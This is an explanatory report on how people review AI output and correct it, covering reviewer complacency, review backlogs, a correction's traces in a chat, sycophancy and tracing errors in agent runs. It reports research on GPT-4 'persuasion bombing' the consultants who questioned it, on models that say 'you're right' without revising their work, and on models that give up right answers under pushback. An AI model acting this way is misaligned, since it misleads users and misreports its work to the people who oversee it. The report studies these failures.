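Checking is less useful when errors are rare, so it is reasonable to check a better system less. But people can easily underestimate how often a system errs, because an error that nobody notices looks like a right answer. Suppose the transport manager checks half of the briefings, 10% of briefings contain errors, and a check catches an error 80% of the time when there is one. The manager then finds errors in 4% of all briefings. Someone who takes 4% as the true error rate will calculate that a check saves 9.6 minutes on average, slightly less than the 10 minutes it takes. The manager then stops checking, and so finds no further errors that might correct the estimate. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who assume an AI is right "don't ever get to the ground truth".

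In the coding study, participants' vigilance may have faded quickly after the agent's code visibly failed its tests. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Across the whole study, people were no better at catching hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat the rapid fading as suggestive.

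For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs, followed its recommendations more readily, and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. Because both groups had an AI, the experiment comes closer than Skitka's study to showing that people pay less attention as an AI becomes more accurate.

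The shorter times do not by themselves show that the recruiters were inattentive, because it is sensible to spend less time on a good adviser's recommendations. Their lower accuracy does suggest that they cut back too far. The rarity of the better AI's mistakes may not be the only cause, though, because a weaker AI may also make cruder mistakes, which are easier to spot and keep people alert regardless of how common they are. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experiment would have to vary how often the same kinds of mistake occur.

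### When output arrives faster than people can review it

Even willing reviewers have limited time. Suppose one reviewer has six hours a day and needs 12 minutes per item, which allows 30 items a day, while AI agents deliver 40. At that pace, the backlog grows by 10 items a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days, which would take the reviewer nearly seven days to clear. To keep up, the reviewer would have to spend only 9 minutes on each item. The table below assumes that one item in ten contains an error and that the reviewer notices 80% of errors in 12 minutes but only 60% in 9. These values are invented.

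| Response | Errors noticed per day | Errors released per day | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 30 items fully, hold the rest | 2.4 | 0.6 | Grows by 10 a day |
| Review all 40 in less time | 2.4 | 1.6 | None |
| Review 30 chosen at random, release the rest | 2.4 | 1.6 | None |
| Review the 30 riskiest, which contain 90% of errors | 2.9 | 1.1 | None |

With these numbers, hurrying through every item is no better than leaving a quarter of them unread, although it looks more responsible. Choosing which items to read helps, as long as someone can tell which ones are risky.

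Delays begin before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because work arrives unevenly. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals and random review times, an item spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) days waiting and under review, where μ is the number of items the reviewer can clear in a day and λ is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 30, an item takes a sixth of a day on average when 24 arrive and a whole day when 29 do. Rejected work adds to the load because it comes back for another review. If the reviewer returns a fifth of everything they see, 24 new items a day become 24/(1 − 0.2) = 30 reviews, the reviewer's full capacity.

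Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how time pressure affects people's answers to puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. People could consult a chatbot that followed hidden instructions to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In one experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the catch rate was 20.4% without a time limit and 12.1% with one. The limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice once they had asked for it. Unfinished answers, which counted as wrong, account for part of the drop.

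Giving each reviewer more AI agents to oversee may strain their attention as well as their time. In a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. A survey cannot show whether the agents caused the fatigue or whether people with heavy workloads use more agents.

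### When to ask an expert and when to try a repair

Experts who can find the source of a failure are usually even scarcer than reviewers. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) works out when to call on them. Its model starts after a test has shown that something is wrong, so it covers locating and repairing the fault but not noticing the failure. The choice is between asking an expert where the fault lies and letting the AI agent redo part of the work straight away.

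In one of their examples, a job has three stages, and the probability that the fault lies in the first is 1/4, in the second 1/4 and in the third 1/2. The repair must restart the job at the faulty stage or earlier. Finishing on time is worth 10. Redoing all three stages costs 2, redoing the last two costs 1, and redoing only the last costs nothing. An expert's diagnosis costs 0.2 and is always right.

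If the agent diagnoses the fault first, it redoes only what it needs to. Repairs reduce the job's value by 0.75 on average and the diagnosis reduces it by 0.2, so the expected value is 10 − 0.75 − 0.2 = 9.05. The agent can instead redo the last stage immediately. This works half the time, leaving the job worth 10. If it fails, the fault must be in one of the first two stages, and diagnosing it then leaves the job worth 8.3 on average. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8.3 = 9.15, slightly better than diagnosing first.

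That calculation assumes the expert is free after the failed attempt. Suppose another job needs the expert then and would lose θ without them. Trying the repair first is then worth 9.15 − 0.5θ, which is more than the 9.05 from asking at the start only if θ is below 0.2. If θ is higher, it is better to ask at the start, while the expert is free. Without a later diagnosis, the agent would have to redo everything after a failed attempt, and trying first would be worth only 9.00.

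A quick repair makes sense when it takes little effort, has a fair chance of success and leaves time to ask for help later. It also makes sense when the diagnosis wouldn't change what the agent does next, for instance when starting over is best wherever the fault lies. But the order of trying a repair and asking for help can reverse when several jobs need the expert from the outset, because asking first then also takes the expert's time away from the other jobs.

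Sending every failure to an expert can be worse than having no experts. Zhou and colleagues simulated a busy system in which diagnosing every failure once would have taken 125% of the experts' time. When the system sent them every failure in order of arrival, it completed 37.2% of jobs on time. When it sent them only selected failures, it completed 88.5%, compared with 87.6% for well-planned automatic repair without experts. The main benefit of being selective was lower repair costs, and net value per job was 8.7% higher than with automatic repair. This benefit depends on good diagnoses. When the system assumed that 78% of diagnoses were right but only 55% were, it did worse than automatic repair.

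A test based on 177 real software defects was less decisive. Compared with automatic repair, selective diagnosis raised on-time completion by 3.27 percentage points and net value by 1.85%, but the confidence interval for net value ranged from a clear loss to a larger gain. The "expert" reports came from AI models that had seen a correct repair, and the queue was simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how human specialists would perform.

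### What restores checking

Making it easier to object is the least demanding remedy supported by randomised evidence. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers caught more errors when they could flag a figure without having to correct it. Other remedies require more of reviewers or the organisation.

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer at least gives them something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in a 2021 paper that making people think before accepting an AI's help can reduce over-reliance. The radiology experiment, however, found no sign that reading the X-ray first improved diagnosis. In simulated drone strikes described in Scientific American, participants first classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and were mostly right. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they reversed their judgement in most cases where it disagreed.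 A first judgement evidently doesn't protect people who then abandon it. It also means more work, because people must do the whole task themselves even on the many items that the AI gets right.

Highlighting doubtful passages takes less effort, because it directs the checking instead of adding to it. Kelley and colleagues cite several experimental designs that warn users or help them audit text, and report that these often improve error detection or speed. But highlights can also lead readers to assume that the rest is safe. Suppose a reader catches half of all errors without highlights, and with them catches 80% of the highlighted errors but only 20% of the others. The overall catch rate rises to 62% if the highlights cover 70% of errors, but falls to 44% if they cover only 40%. Systems that are consistently wrong, like Sonnet on the unsafe robot tasks, will leave some of their worst errors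 unmarked. A fair trial would therefore have to count the errors outside the highlights, as well as the good passages that readers change needlessly because they were highlighted.

Showing people the sources may be safer than showing them the AI's reasoning, though people then have to read the sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a 2023 study of fact-checking, people judged whether claims were true with the help of either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved from reference texts. They relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong, often because they found them convincing. On the claims where the explanations were wrong, people with only the passages were right 54% of the time and people with no help 49%, a small difference given how much results varied. But the passages did not mislead people as the explanations did.

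Paying people for accuracy and giving them immediate feedback has the clearest measured effect on whether they reject bad advice. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 450 people to work with both pay and feedback or with neither. People in the first group each earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, pay and feedback raised the share who rejected its advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. The share who followed its right answers also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%. There was no time limit, so the extra care may have taken them longer.

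The results look less impressive beside people's accuracy on the one puzzle that each of them solved without the chatbot:

| Puzzles answered correctly | Without pay and feedback | With pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but did little to reduce the harm from a faulty chatbot. With or without these incentives, access to the chatbot reduced accuracy by a little under 30% in relative terms, compared with working alone.

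The experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it cannot show which mattered. Evidence on pay alone is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus had no meaningful effect, whereas *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that payment made people more likely to override an AI and improved their accuracy. But payment did little to restore their willingness to admit ignorance. Without AI advice, unpaid people declined to answer 35% of the time and paid people 39%. With advice, these figures fell to 1% and 7%. This matters in a review process because saying "I don't know" often sends a doubtful item to somebody who can find out.

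Immediate feedback is also hard to provide in ordinary work because nobody knows the right answer at the time. Planting known errors makes it possible, since the organisation knows where they are and can tell reviewers at once whether they found them. Airport security does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. No published trial appears to have planted errors in AI output at a workplace and measured how many more real errors reviewers caught. The coding study gives some reason to expect a benefit, but if vigilance fades after one correct task, the planted errors would have to be frequent.

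Planting errors would at least let organisations measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which few know. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Planting errors also makes reviewers spend time on false problems, and someone must reliably remove every planted error they miss.

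There also seems to be no trial of rotating reviewers with AI output that reports errors caught and time spent. The case for rotation rests on older findings, such as Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring and the fresh crew members who corrected misreadings in control rooms. A new reviewer needs time to learn the background and may miss errors that only someone familiar with the work would recognise. Rotating people through work without AI could also maintain the skills that checking needs. MIT News reports a study in which people who relied on AI to verify news for a month became worse at spotting false news without it.

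## What happens when a user tells a model it is wrong

People who find a mistake in a chatbot's answer often point it out in the same chat and ask for a new answer. This leaves the mistake in the conversation, where it can affect whatever the model writes next.

### How a correction enters the conversation

Each time a user sends a message, a chat system normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies, and the model generates text to follow it. Suppose the transport manager has received the briefing that reports 12% growth and writes, "Compare this year with last year, not with 2021." The model now works from the original request, its own faulty briefing and the correction. If u₁ and u₂ are the manager's messages and a₁ is the briefing, the model draws its second answer, a₂, from the probability distribution

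p(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂).

The vertical bar means "given", so the new briefing depends partly on the wrong one. The new briefing may state 2% growth in its first line and still propose the extra routes that only 12% growth would justify.

Contamination means that traces of a rejected interpretation remain in a model's answer after the user has corrected it. *Clarification Is Not Correction*, a study from Meta by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), counts traces in an answer's wording, meaning or structure. In one example, a user asks for help polishing a memo "for tomorrow's review". The model assumes a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem, which has to establish why a rollout failed. The model adds root causes and remedies, but the memo still presents the failure as a learning moment and is vague about the operational details.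 Forgetting can't explain this, because the correction is short, recent and explicit.

Lin and colleagues compare the model with an ideal reasoner, much like the one in the radiology experiment, who considers several interpretations of a request and reweighs them when the user clarifies it. Suppose the two meanings of "review" are equally likely at first, and the clarification is 20 times as likely if the user meant a postmortem as if they meant a board meeting. The probability of a board meeting should then fall from 50% to about 5%. If the reasoner had started out 99% sure of the board meeting, the same clarification would lower that probability only to 83%. These figures are illustrative, and researchers can only infer such probabilities from a model's behavior, but the example shows why a model can keep its early guess even after a clear correction.

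### Corrections that leave traces

Lin and colleagues generated 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding, and wrote another 50 by hand. Each task began with an ambiguous request, which a later message clarified. They also presented the same information in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and on 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%.

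Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the explicit instructions equally well in both orders, at about 74%. This is consistent with answers that obeyed each instruction but still suited the wrong purpose. However, the order effect could also arise because models give more weight to text in certain positions, and contamination did not rise consistently in this experiment.

Performance suffered most in coding. When the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded on 24.4% of coding tasks and 69.3% of writing tasks, and the average contamination score was about twice as high in coding (0.256 compared with 0.125). A writer can change the tone of one paragraph without touching the next, but a wrong assumption in a program may determine what data the program accepts and how its parts connect.

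An apology or a "you're right" doesn't reliably show that the model has fixed the work. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but revised their work in 86.4%. In writing, they revised their work more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the correction (84.0%).

Both models date from 2025. Lin and colleagues chose them because newer preview versions might have changed while the paper was under review. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, including its own. The experiments therefore show that contamination happens, but not how common it is in current models or other companies' products.

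### How earlier replies cause later errors

Research on this problem largely began with *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025). They split complete instructions for six kinds of task into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one fragment per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the complete instruction at the start. GPT-4.1's success at writing database queries, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0%.

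When the models received all the fragments in one message, they achieved about 95% of their normal performance, so the split wording does not explain their worse results in longer conversations. Laban and colleagues found that in those conversations the models guessed the missing details, offered complete solutions too early and then relied on them. When each task was run ten times, a model's near-best score was about 15% lower in the longer conversations, and the gap between its near-best and near-worst scores was more than twice as large.

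The simulated users only added details and never told the model it was wrong. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections by giving models math problems containing wrong values, then having the user correct the values one message at a time. Four small open models reached the right answer in 59% to 81% of cases.

Chen and colleagues also examined failures on problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once. They attributed roughly 70% to 90% of these failures to earlier replies, which either contained an error that the model repeated or set up a misleading context. The rest were new mistakes in the last reply. GPT-4o classified the failures, so the percentages depend on its judgement. Wrong final answers resembled the models' previous replies about as closely as right ones did, so the models reused bad work as readily as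 good work.

Real conversations contain the same problem. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 continue 150 conversations between people and chatbots. Another model then looked for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 14.3% of 729 turns, and at least one turn in 39.3% of the conversations. The most common fault was following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. In another conversation, a user received code for UMAP, a method of charting data, and then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model introduced a bug by copying a UMAP setting from its earlier reply, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out of its context.

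Long conversations can also confuse models simply because they contain more text. To test whether length was the cause, Huang, Choshen and colleagues took 96 flagged turns and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new answers was flagged. This is good evidence against length as the cause, but the result is less impressive than it seems, because a model can hardly carry over an error from a reply that has been removed. The turns were also chosen because they had gone wrong once, so some might have gone right on a second attempt even with the original text.

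### When a model defends its answer

The users in these experiments knew what they wanted, but people at work often only suspect the model is wrong and challenge it to find out. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school, Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this with GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

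When consultants questioned its analysis, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support the same conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments about its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Co-author Hila Lifshitz attributes it to a design that favours adoption and anchors on the user's first interaction.

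Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, while Walsh describes 72 who tried to validate the model's output. Both numbers could be right if the 72 were part of the 244.

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and he doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He writes that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor's judgement. The model's age limits how far the study's findings apply to current products. The lack of a clear answer is a more serious problem, because a model defending a sound recommendation could produce much the same transcript as one defending a bad one. Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong, but gives no figure for how often. The study is therefore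 better evidence of how GPT-4 argued than of how much harm its arguments did.

### When a model gives up a right answer

Other tests have found the opposite failure. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time when users pushed back. When their first answer was wrong, the same kind of pushback led them to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

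These rates determine whether it is worth challenging a model without any evidence. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, r the chance that a challenge turns a wrong answer into a right one, and f the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Challenging every answer improves accuracy only if

e·r > (1 − e)·f.

If a model corrects 13% of its wrong answers when challenged but abandons 42% of its right ones, challenging every answer improves accuracy only if more than 76% of the answers were wrong to begin with. If 70 out of 100 answers start out right, challenging all of them loses about 29 right answers and gains about 4, which leaves about 45 right.

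Larger models change their answers less often, but they still do. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model. When users asserted something false, between 13% and 27.5% of initially correct judgements became wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed its answer in 18% of trials.

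A model that never changed its answer would do well on such a test, but it would also ignore users who were right. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) therefore separates corrections from capitulations, using about 760,000 trials on eleven frontier models. Because a model's answers can vary without any pushback, Huang and Zhang compared each challenge with a control with the user's line deleted. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written reasoning.

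The wording of the challenge also affected which models gave way. Huang and Zhang ranked the models by how they responded when a user asserted the opposite answer and again when a user only expressed doubt, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. A model that withstands "No, it's 2%" may therefore give way to "Are you sure?", or the reverse. Models were most likely to change their answers when they were close to undecided, but a large share of the changes came on questions where they had been certain.

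The tendency to side with the user seems to persist in newer models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on decisions where people already leaned one way. Every model gave more considerations for that leaning than against it, and there was no trend towards more agreement over time. The test did not measure whether models accept false corrections.

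### Why the reply to a challenge is weak evidence

A model's reply to a challenge is informative only if the model responds differently when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a model concedes 60% of the time when its answer was wrong and 40% of the time when it was right. If 10% of its answers are wrong, a concession raises the probability of an error from 10% to about 14%, and a firm defence lowers it to about 7%. Neither reply should change the user's mind much. Suppose instead that the user checks the answer against the source data, and that this check finds 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of right answers. If the check reports an error, the probability rises from 10% to 82%.

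The percentages are invented, but they show why models' stubbornness and compliance lead to the same advice. A stubborn model defends wrong answers as well as right ones, and a compliant model concedes right answers as well as wrong ones, so the defence or concession is weaker evidence of whether the answer was correct. The user usually can't tell which tendency is at work, and results from Huang and Zhang suggest this may depend on how the user phrases the challenge.

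A single reply can show both failures. Agreeing with the user takes one sentence, while rebuilding a plan or a program takes much more work, so a model can concede the point and keep most of what it wrote. In Lin and colleagues' coding tasks, models acknowledged a correction but did not revise the code.

Unlike a bare objection, a challenge that contains new evidence can give the model what it needs to correct its answer. If the transport manager pastes in last year's passenger numbers, the model can calculate the right figure whether or not it tends to agree with users. The manager can also verify the result without asking the model again. The consultant study likewise recommends checking facts outside the chat.

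### Restarting with a full statement

A correction is most likely to work when the wrong answer is no longer in the model's context. The simplest way to achieve this is to open a new chat and restate the whole task with the correction included. The 2025 preprint of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends this and supports it with a comparison of average success across four kinds of task: code, database queries, mathematics and instructions to other software.

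| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All fragments in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One fragment per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One fragment per message, then all restated in the same chat | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Restating everything in the same chat recovered only about half the loss. GPT-4o mini scored 18 points higher, and GPT-4o 14 points higher, when given the same fragments in a single message. The models had the same information about the task in both cases, so the earlier exchange probably caused the difference.

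Writing a full statement takes effort, especially after a long conversation. The preprint suggests asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and copying the result into a new chat, but the result can include the mistake. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a separate reviewer model that extracted the user's requirements and then checked the earlier replies against them. With the reviewer's analysis, the main model solved 80% of a set of difficult mathematics problems when the reviewer extracted the requirements from the user's messages alone. It solved only 40% when the reviewer could also see the earlier replies during extraction, compared with 60% with no reviewer. On coding problems, letting the reviewer see the replies during extraction lowered the figure from 53% to 11%.

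These were single runs on problems chosen for their difficulty, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But telling the reviewer to ignore the earlier replies did not eliminate the gap. A user who asks a chatbot for a consolidated statement therefore has reason to compare it with their own messages before using it. The same risk applies to the "judge agents" recommended in the consultant study, which are AI systems that criticise other systems' output, because a judge that reads the original model's reasoning may adopt its mistake.

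### Dropping or rebuilding the earlier replies

Developers can also build software that removes the model's replies and keeps the user's messages, an option ordinary users rarely have. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* compared several versions of this approach. In the table below, GPT-5.4 mini wrote database queries after a user had revealed the task in fragments, and GPT-5.4 used diagnostic tools to handle technical support calls to a telephone company.

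| What the model saw | Database queries | Technical support |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% | 68.4% |
| The conversation with the model's replies removed | 69.2% | 0% |
| The user's messages joined into one | 63.6% | Not reported |
| A faithful summary of the conversation | 53.3% | Not reported |
| A statement rebuilt from the user's messages | 75.7% | 57.9% |

Removing the model's replies worked for database queries because the user's messages contained the whole task. In technical support, the results of each diagnostic test existed only in the text that the software removed, so the model repeated its tests until it ran out of steps. It scored zero in every run, as did two other models. A model that acts over many steps needs its record of what it has done, even if some of that record is wrong.

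Most chats fall between these two cases. Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' later messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation. But a model can't carry out a request such as "make the second sentence sharper" without seeing the sentence. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the answers were often at least as good as those based on the full conversation, and typically about a quarter shorter.

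The faithful summary in the table did not help, probably because the two studies tested different things. A summary removes clutter from an ordinary chat, but after a misunderstanding it can preserve the error. The summarising model was instructed to preserve content, and in 340 summaries it flagged no errors in the earlier replies.

To rebuild the task, a separate model writes down what the user has asked for, using only the user's messages. It then checks the earlier replies against that statement and replaces the conversation with the statement and any work it judges correct. This method produced the best result on the database queries and raised success on a set of coding tasks from 83.0% to 92.0%. The benefit on mathematics is harder to interpret because the separate model had often solved the problem itself.

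Rebuilding removes errors but also discards useful work, despite the step meant to keep it. When the researchers planted a false statement in earlier replies, the rebuilt version left it out 97.6% of the time. But in a related test, rebuilding kept only 5 of 66 passages that the model had written naturally, and none of the useful ones. On real chats, GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, preferred the answers from rebuilt conversations by a wide margin, but in another check three other judges preferred the simpler method of removing the replies.

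### Rolling back the conversation

Rollback means returning the conversation to its state before the error. Some products let a user do this by editing an earlier message and continuing from there, which leaves the misunderstanding out of the new version. Rollback also discards any useful work that came after the error.

Lin and colleagues tested a weaker form, in which the wrong answer stayed in the conversation and the user told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. The model's success rate on the tasks rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The researchers describe the test as a small check on their explanation, not a general solution.

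Branching is closer to a true rollback. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a tool that lets the user save a conversation at any point, explore an idea in a separate copy, and then return to the saved version with only selected messages from the copy. In 30 software scenarios with distracting explorations, branching improved response quality by 2.5% and cut the average conversation from 31 messages to 13. The quality gain reached 13.2% in some complex scenarios. These detours were deliberate, so a user would know when to save, but someone the model has misunderstood may not notice until several messages later and must then work out how far to go back.

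### Locating the faulty turn

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci for finding that point. Loci treats each exchange as adding a condition to the model's picture of what the user wants. If the user rejects the model's proposal, at least one condition may be wrong. For each remaining possibility, Loci works out which conditions would have to be wrong if that possibility were true.

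Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m.", and the model records "before 6 p.m.". It also records, correctly, that the flight must be direct and cost less than €200. The user rejects the only flight that meets all three conditions. Three flights remain. Two break only the time condition, and the third breaks the other two. If each recorded condition has a 90% chance of being right, a simple version of the method gives a flight a factor of 0.9 for each condition it meets and 0.1 for each it breaks:

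- Each flight that breaks only the time condition: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081
- The flight that breaks the other two conditions: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

Flights that break the time condition have 0.162 of the total weight of 0.171, so the probability that the time condition is wrong is about 95%. For each of the other conditions, it is about 5%. Loci deletes a condition when this probability is high, asks the user to confirm it when the probability is moderate, and otherwise keeps it.

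Morosini and colleagues tested Loci in a guessing game in which a small Llama model asked free-form questions and sometimes misinterpreted the replies. After a wrong guess, reaching the right answer took an average of 8.1 further exchanges with Loci, 20.2 when checking the most recent conditions first, and 41.8 when restarting. Across four categories of object, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative in each.

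Restarting did badly here partly because the model had to ask all its questions again. A user who can state the whole task in one message avoids this. In a second test, on requests for services such as hotels, each lost requirement took only one question to recover. Restarting took 3.17 exchanges on average and Loci took 2.63, so Loci's advantage was much smaller than in the first test.

Recovery took longer when the same Llama model ranked its own earlier interpretations by how likely they were to need repair than when Loci ranked them. Loci reduced the number of exchanges by 41.1%, even when both methods checked every suspected condition with the user. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misinterpretation may also affect the model's diagnosis of its mistake.

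Loci works only when software can list all the possible answers and the user's aim stays fixed, so it suits booking flights and hotels better than writing memos. It also treats a rejected proposal as a sign of misunderstanding, although the user may have changed their mind.

### Avoiding the wrong answer in the first place

If a wrong answer is hard to remove, a model can help by not answering too early. In another small experiment, Lin and colleagues compared several policies for handling ambiguous requests. When the model answered directly, it committed to a wrong interpretation 40.0% of the time. Listing its assumptions reduced this to 27.3%, and asking a question first reduced it to zero. Even then, some contamination remained unless the model also rebuilt its answer from the clarified request.

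Developers can also train models to hold back when they lack information. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for this. The model's performance in fragmented conversations rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its performance with a complete instruction.

Waiting cannot help when the user's first message looks complete but contains a mistake that the user corrects later, as in Chen and colleagues' mathematics problems. They trained models on conversations that gave information in pieces, rewarding right answers and also answers similar to those the model would give if it had all the correct information in one message. On problems with corrected values, average success across the four small models rose from 66.8% to 77.6%. Rewarding right answers alone raised it to 76.8%, so most of that gain came from practice with difficult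 conversations. Rewarding similarity as well made more difference when users only added information. Success on those mathematics problems rose from 59.3% to 72.2% when only right answers were rewarded and to 78.1% with both rewards.

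## Tracing a mistake back through an agent's work

A misunderstanding in a chat is usually a few messages back, in text the user can reread. But after an error, an agent can take dozens of steps in several programs before anyone sees a result that looks wrong, and that result doesn't show where the error began.

For example, the transport manager asks an agent to arrange a two-night conference trip. On a booking site, the agent mistakes the hotel's nightly price of €120 for the price of the whole stay. It enters €120 in a spreadsheet, adds €90 for the train and €60 for meals, and gets €270. It then emails the finance department to request that amount. The manager learns that the trip costs €390 when the hotel's bill arrives.

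Only the first step was wrong. The spreadsheet adds up correctly, and the email matches the spreadsheet. If x₀ is the value that the agent takes from the source, and each later step k applies an operation fₖ to the value before it, then

xₖ = fₖ(xₖ₋₁).

An error in the initial input x₀ can carry through to the end even when every step fₖ is correct. Someone who checks each step against the one before it won't find the error until they compare x₀ with the booking page. If they then correct only the email, the spreadsheet stays wrong, and so does anything else that draws on it.

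*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real agent that made almost the same mistake, recording nightly prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget but left the lodging total unchanged. A traditional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

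### Which step is the source

Zhang and colleagues define the source as the earliest recorded step that introduced a decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end. Steps that only pass the error on do not count. If one agent gives another a wrong instruction and the second follows it faithfully, the instruction is the source.

The mistake that caused a failure may be in the middle of a chain of steps. *DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing agents' failures, gives an example in which one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the resulting count. The mistake was at step 16. The method tests whether a correct alternative was possible at a given step, and whether choosing it would have turned the failure into a success.

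Even people with the full record often disagree about the source of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students examine failed runs. Two students who examined the same run named the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. The annotators for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the benchmark for agents that operate computers, agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. The two groups examined different tasks, but the gap suggests that people agree more readily on whether a run failed than on which step caused the failure.

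Automated tracing is not yet reliable. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,140 failed runs, with a median of 48 steps after the one where the error began. The best of five existing methods identified that exact step in 13.2% of the runs. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which retrieves the original records and checks whether the error was already in an earlier instruction, identified it in 24.1%. All the methods used the same AI model, and a stronger one might do better.

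One of the weakest methods, repeatedly halving the record to locate the fault, succeeded in 3.4% of runs. Programmers use a similar technique successfully when they can test whether each version of a program works, but there is usually no such test for a half-finished travel plan.

Finding the agent responsible for a mistake is easier than finding the step. On one set of runs, *FALAT* (2026), another tracing method, identified the right agent 73.0% of the time and the right step 29.1% of the time. Knowing the agent narrows the search, but that agent may have taken dozens of steps.

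### Separating noticing, localisation and repair

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* tests whether agents can recover from their own mistakes. The researchers did not plant any errors. They had six AI models attempt 184 tasks on a computer with up to 17 applications, and kept 619 failed runs from tasks that the model had failed three times out of three. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run, and the researchers repaired any unrelated earlier slips so that only one error remained. The errors fell into 12 types in four categories:

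| Category | Share of runs | Types of error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | Ineffective action, misjudged progress, misread state of the computer, missed detail |
| Termination | 23.5% | Running out of steps, stopping too early |
| Planning | 21.2% | Invented data, wrong scope, misunderstood objective |
| Execution | 19.1% | Wrong button, misplaced click or typing, wrong text or value |

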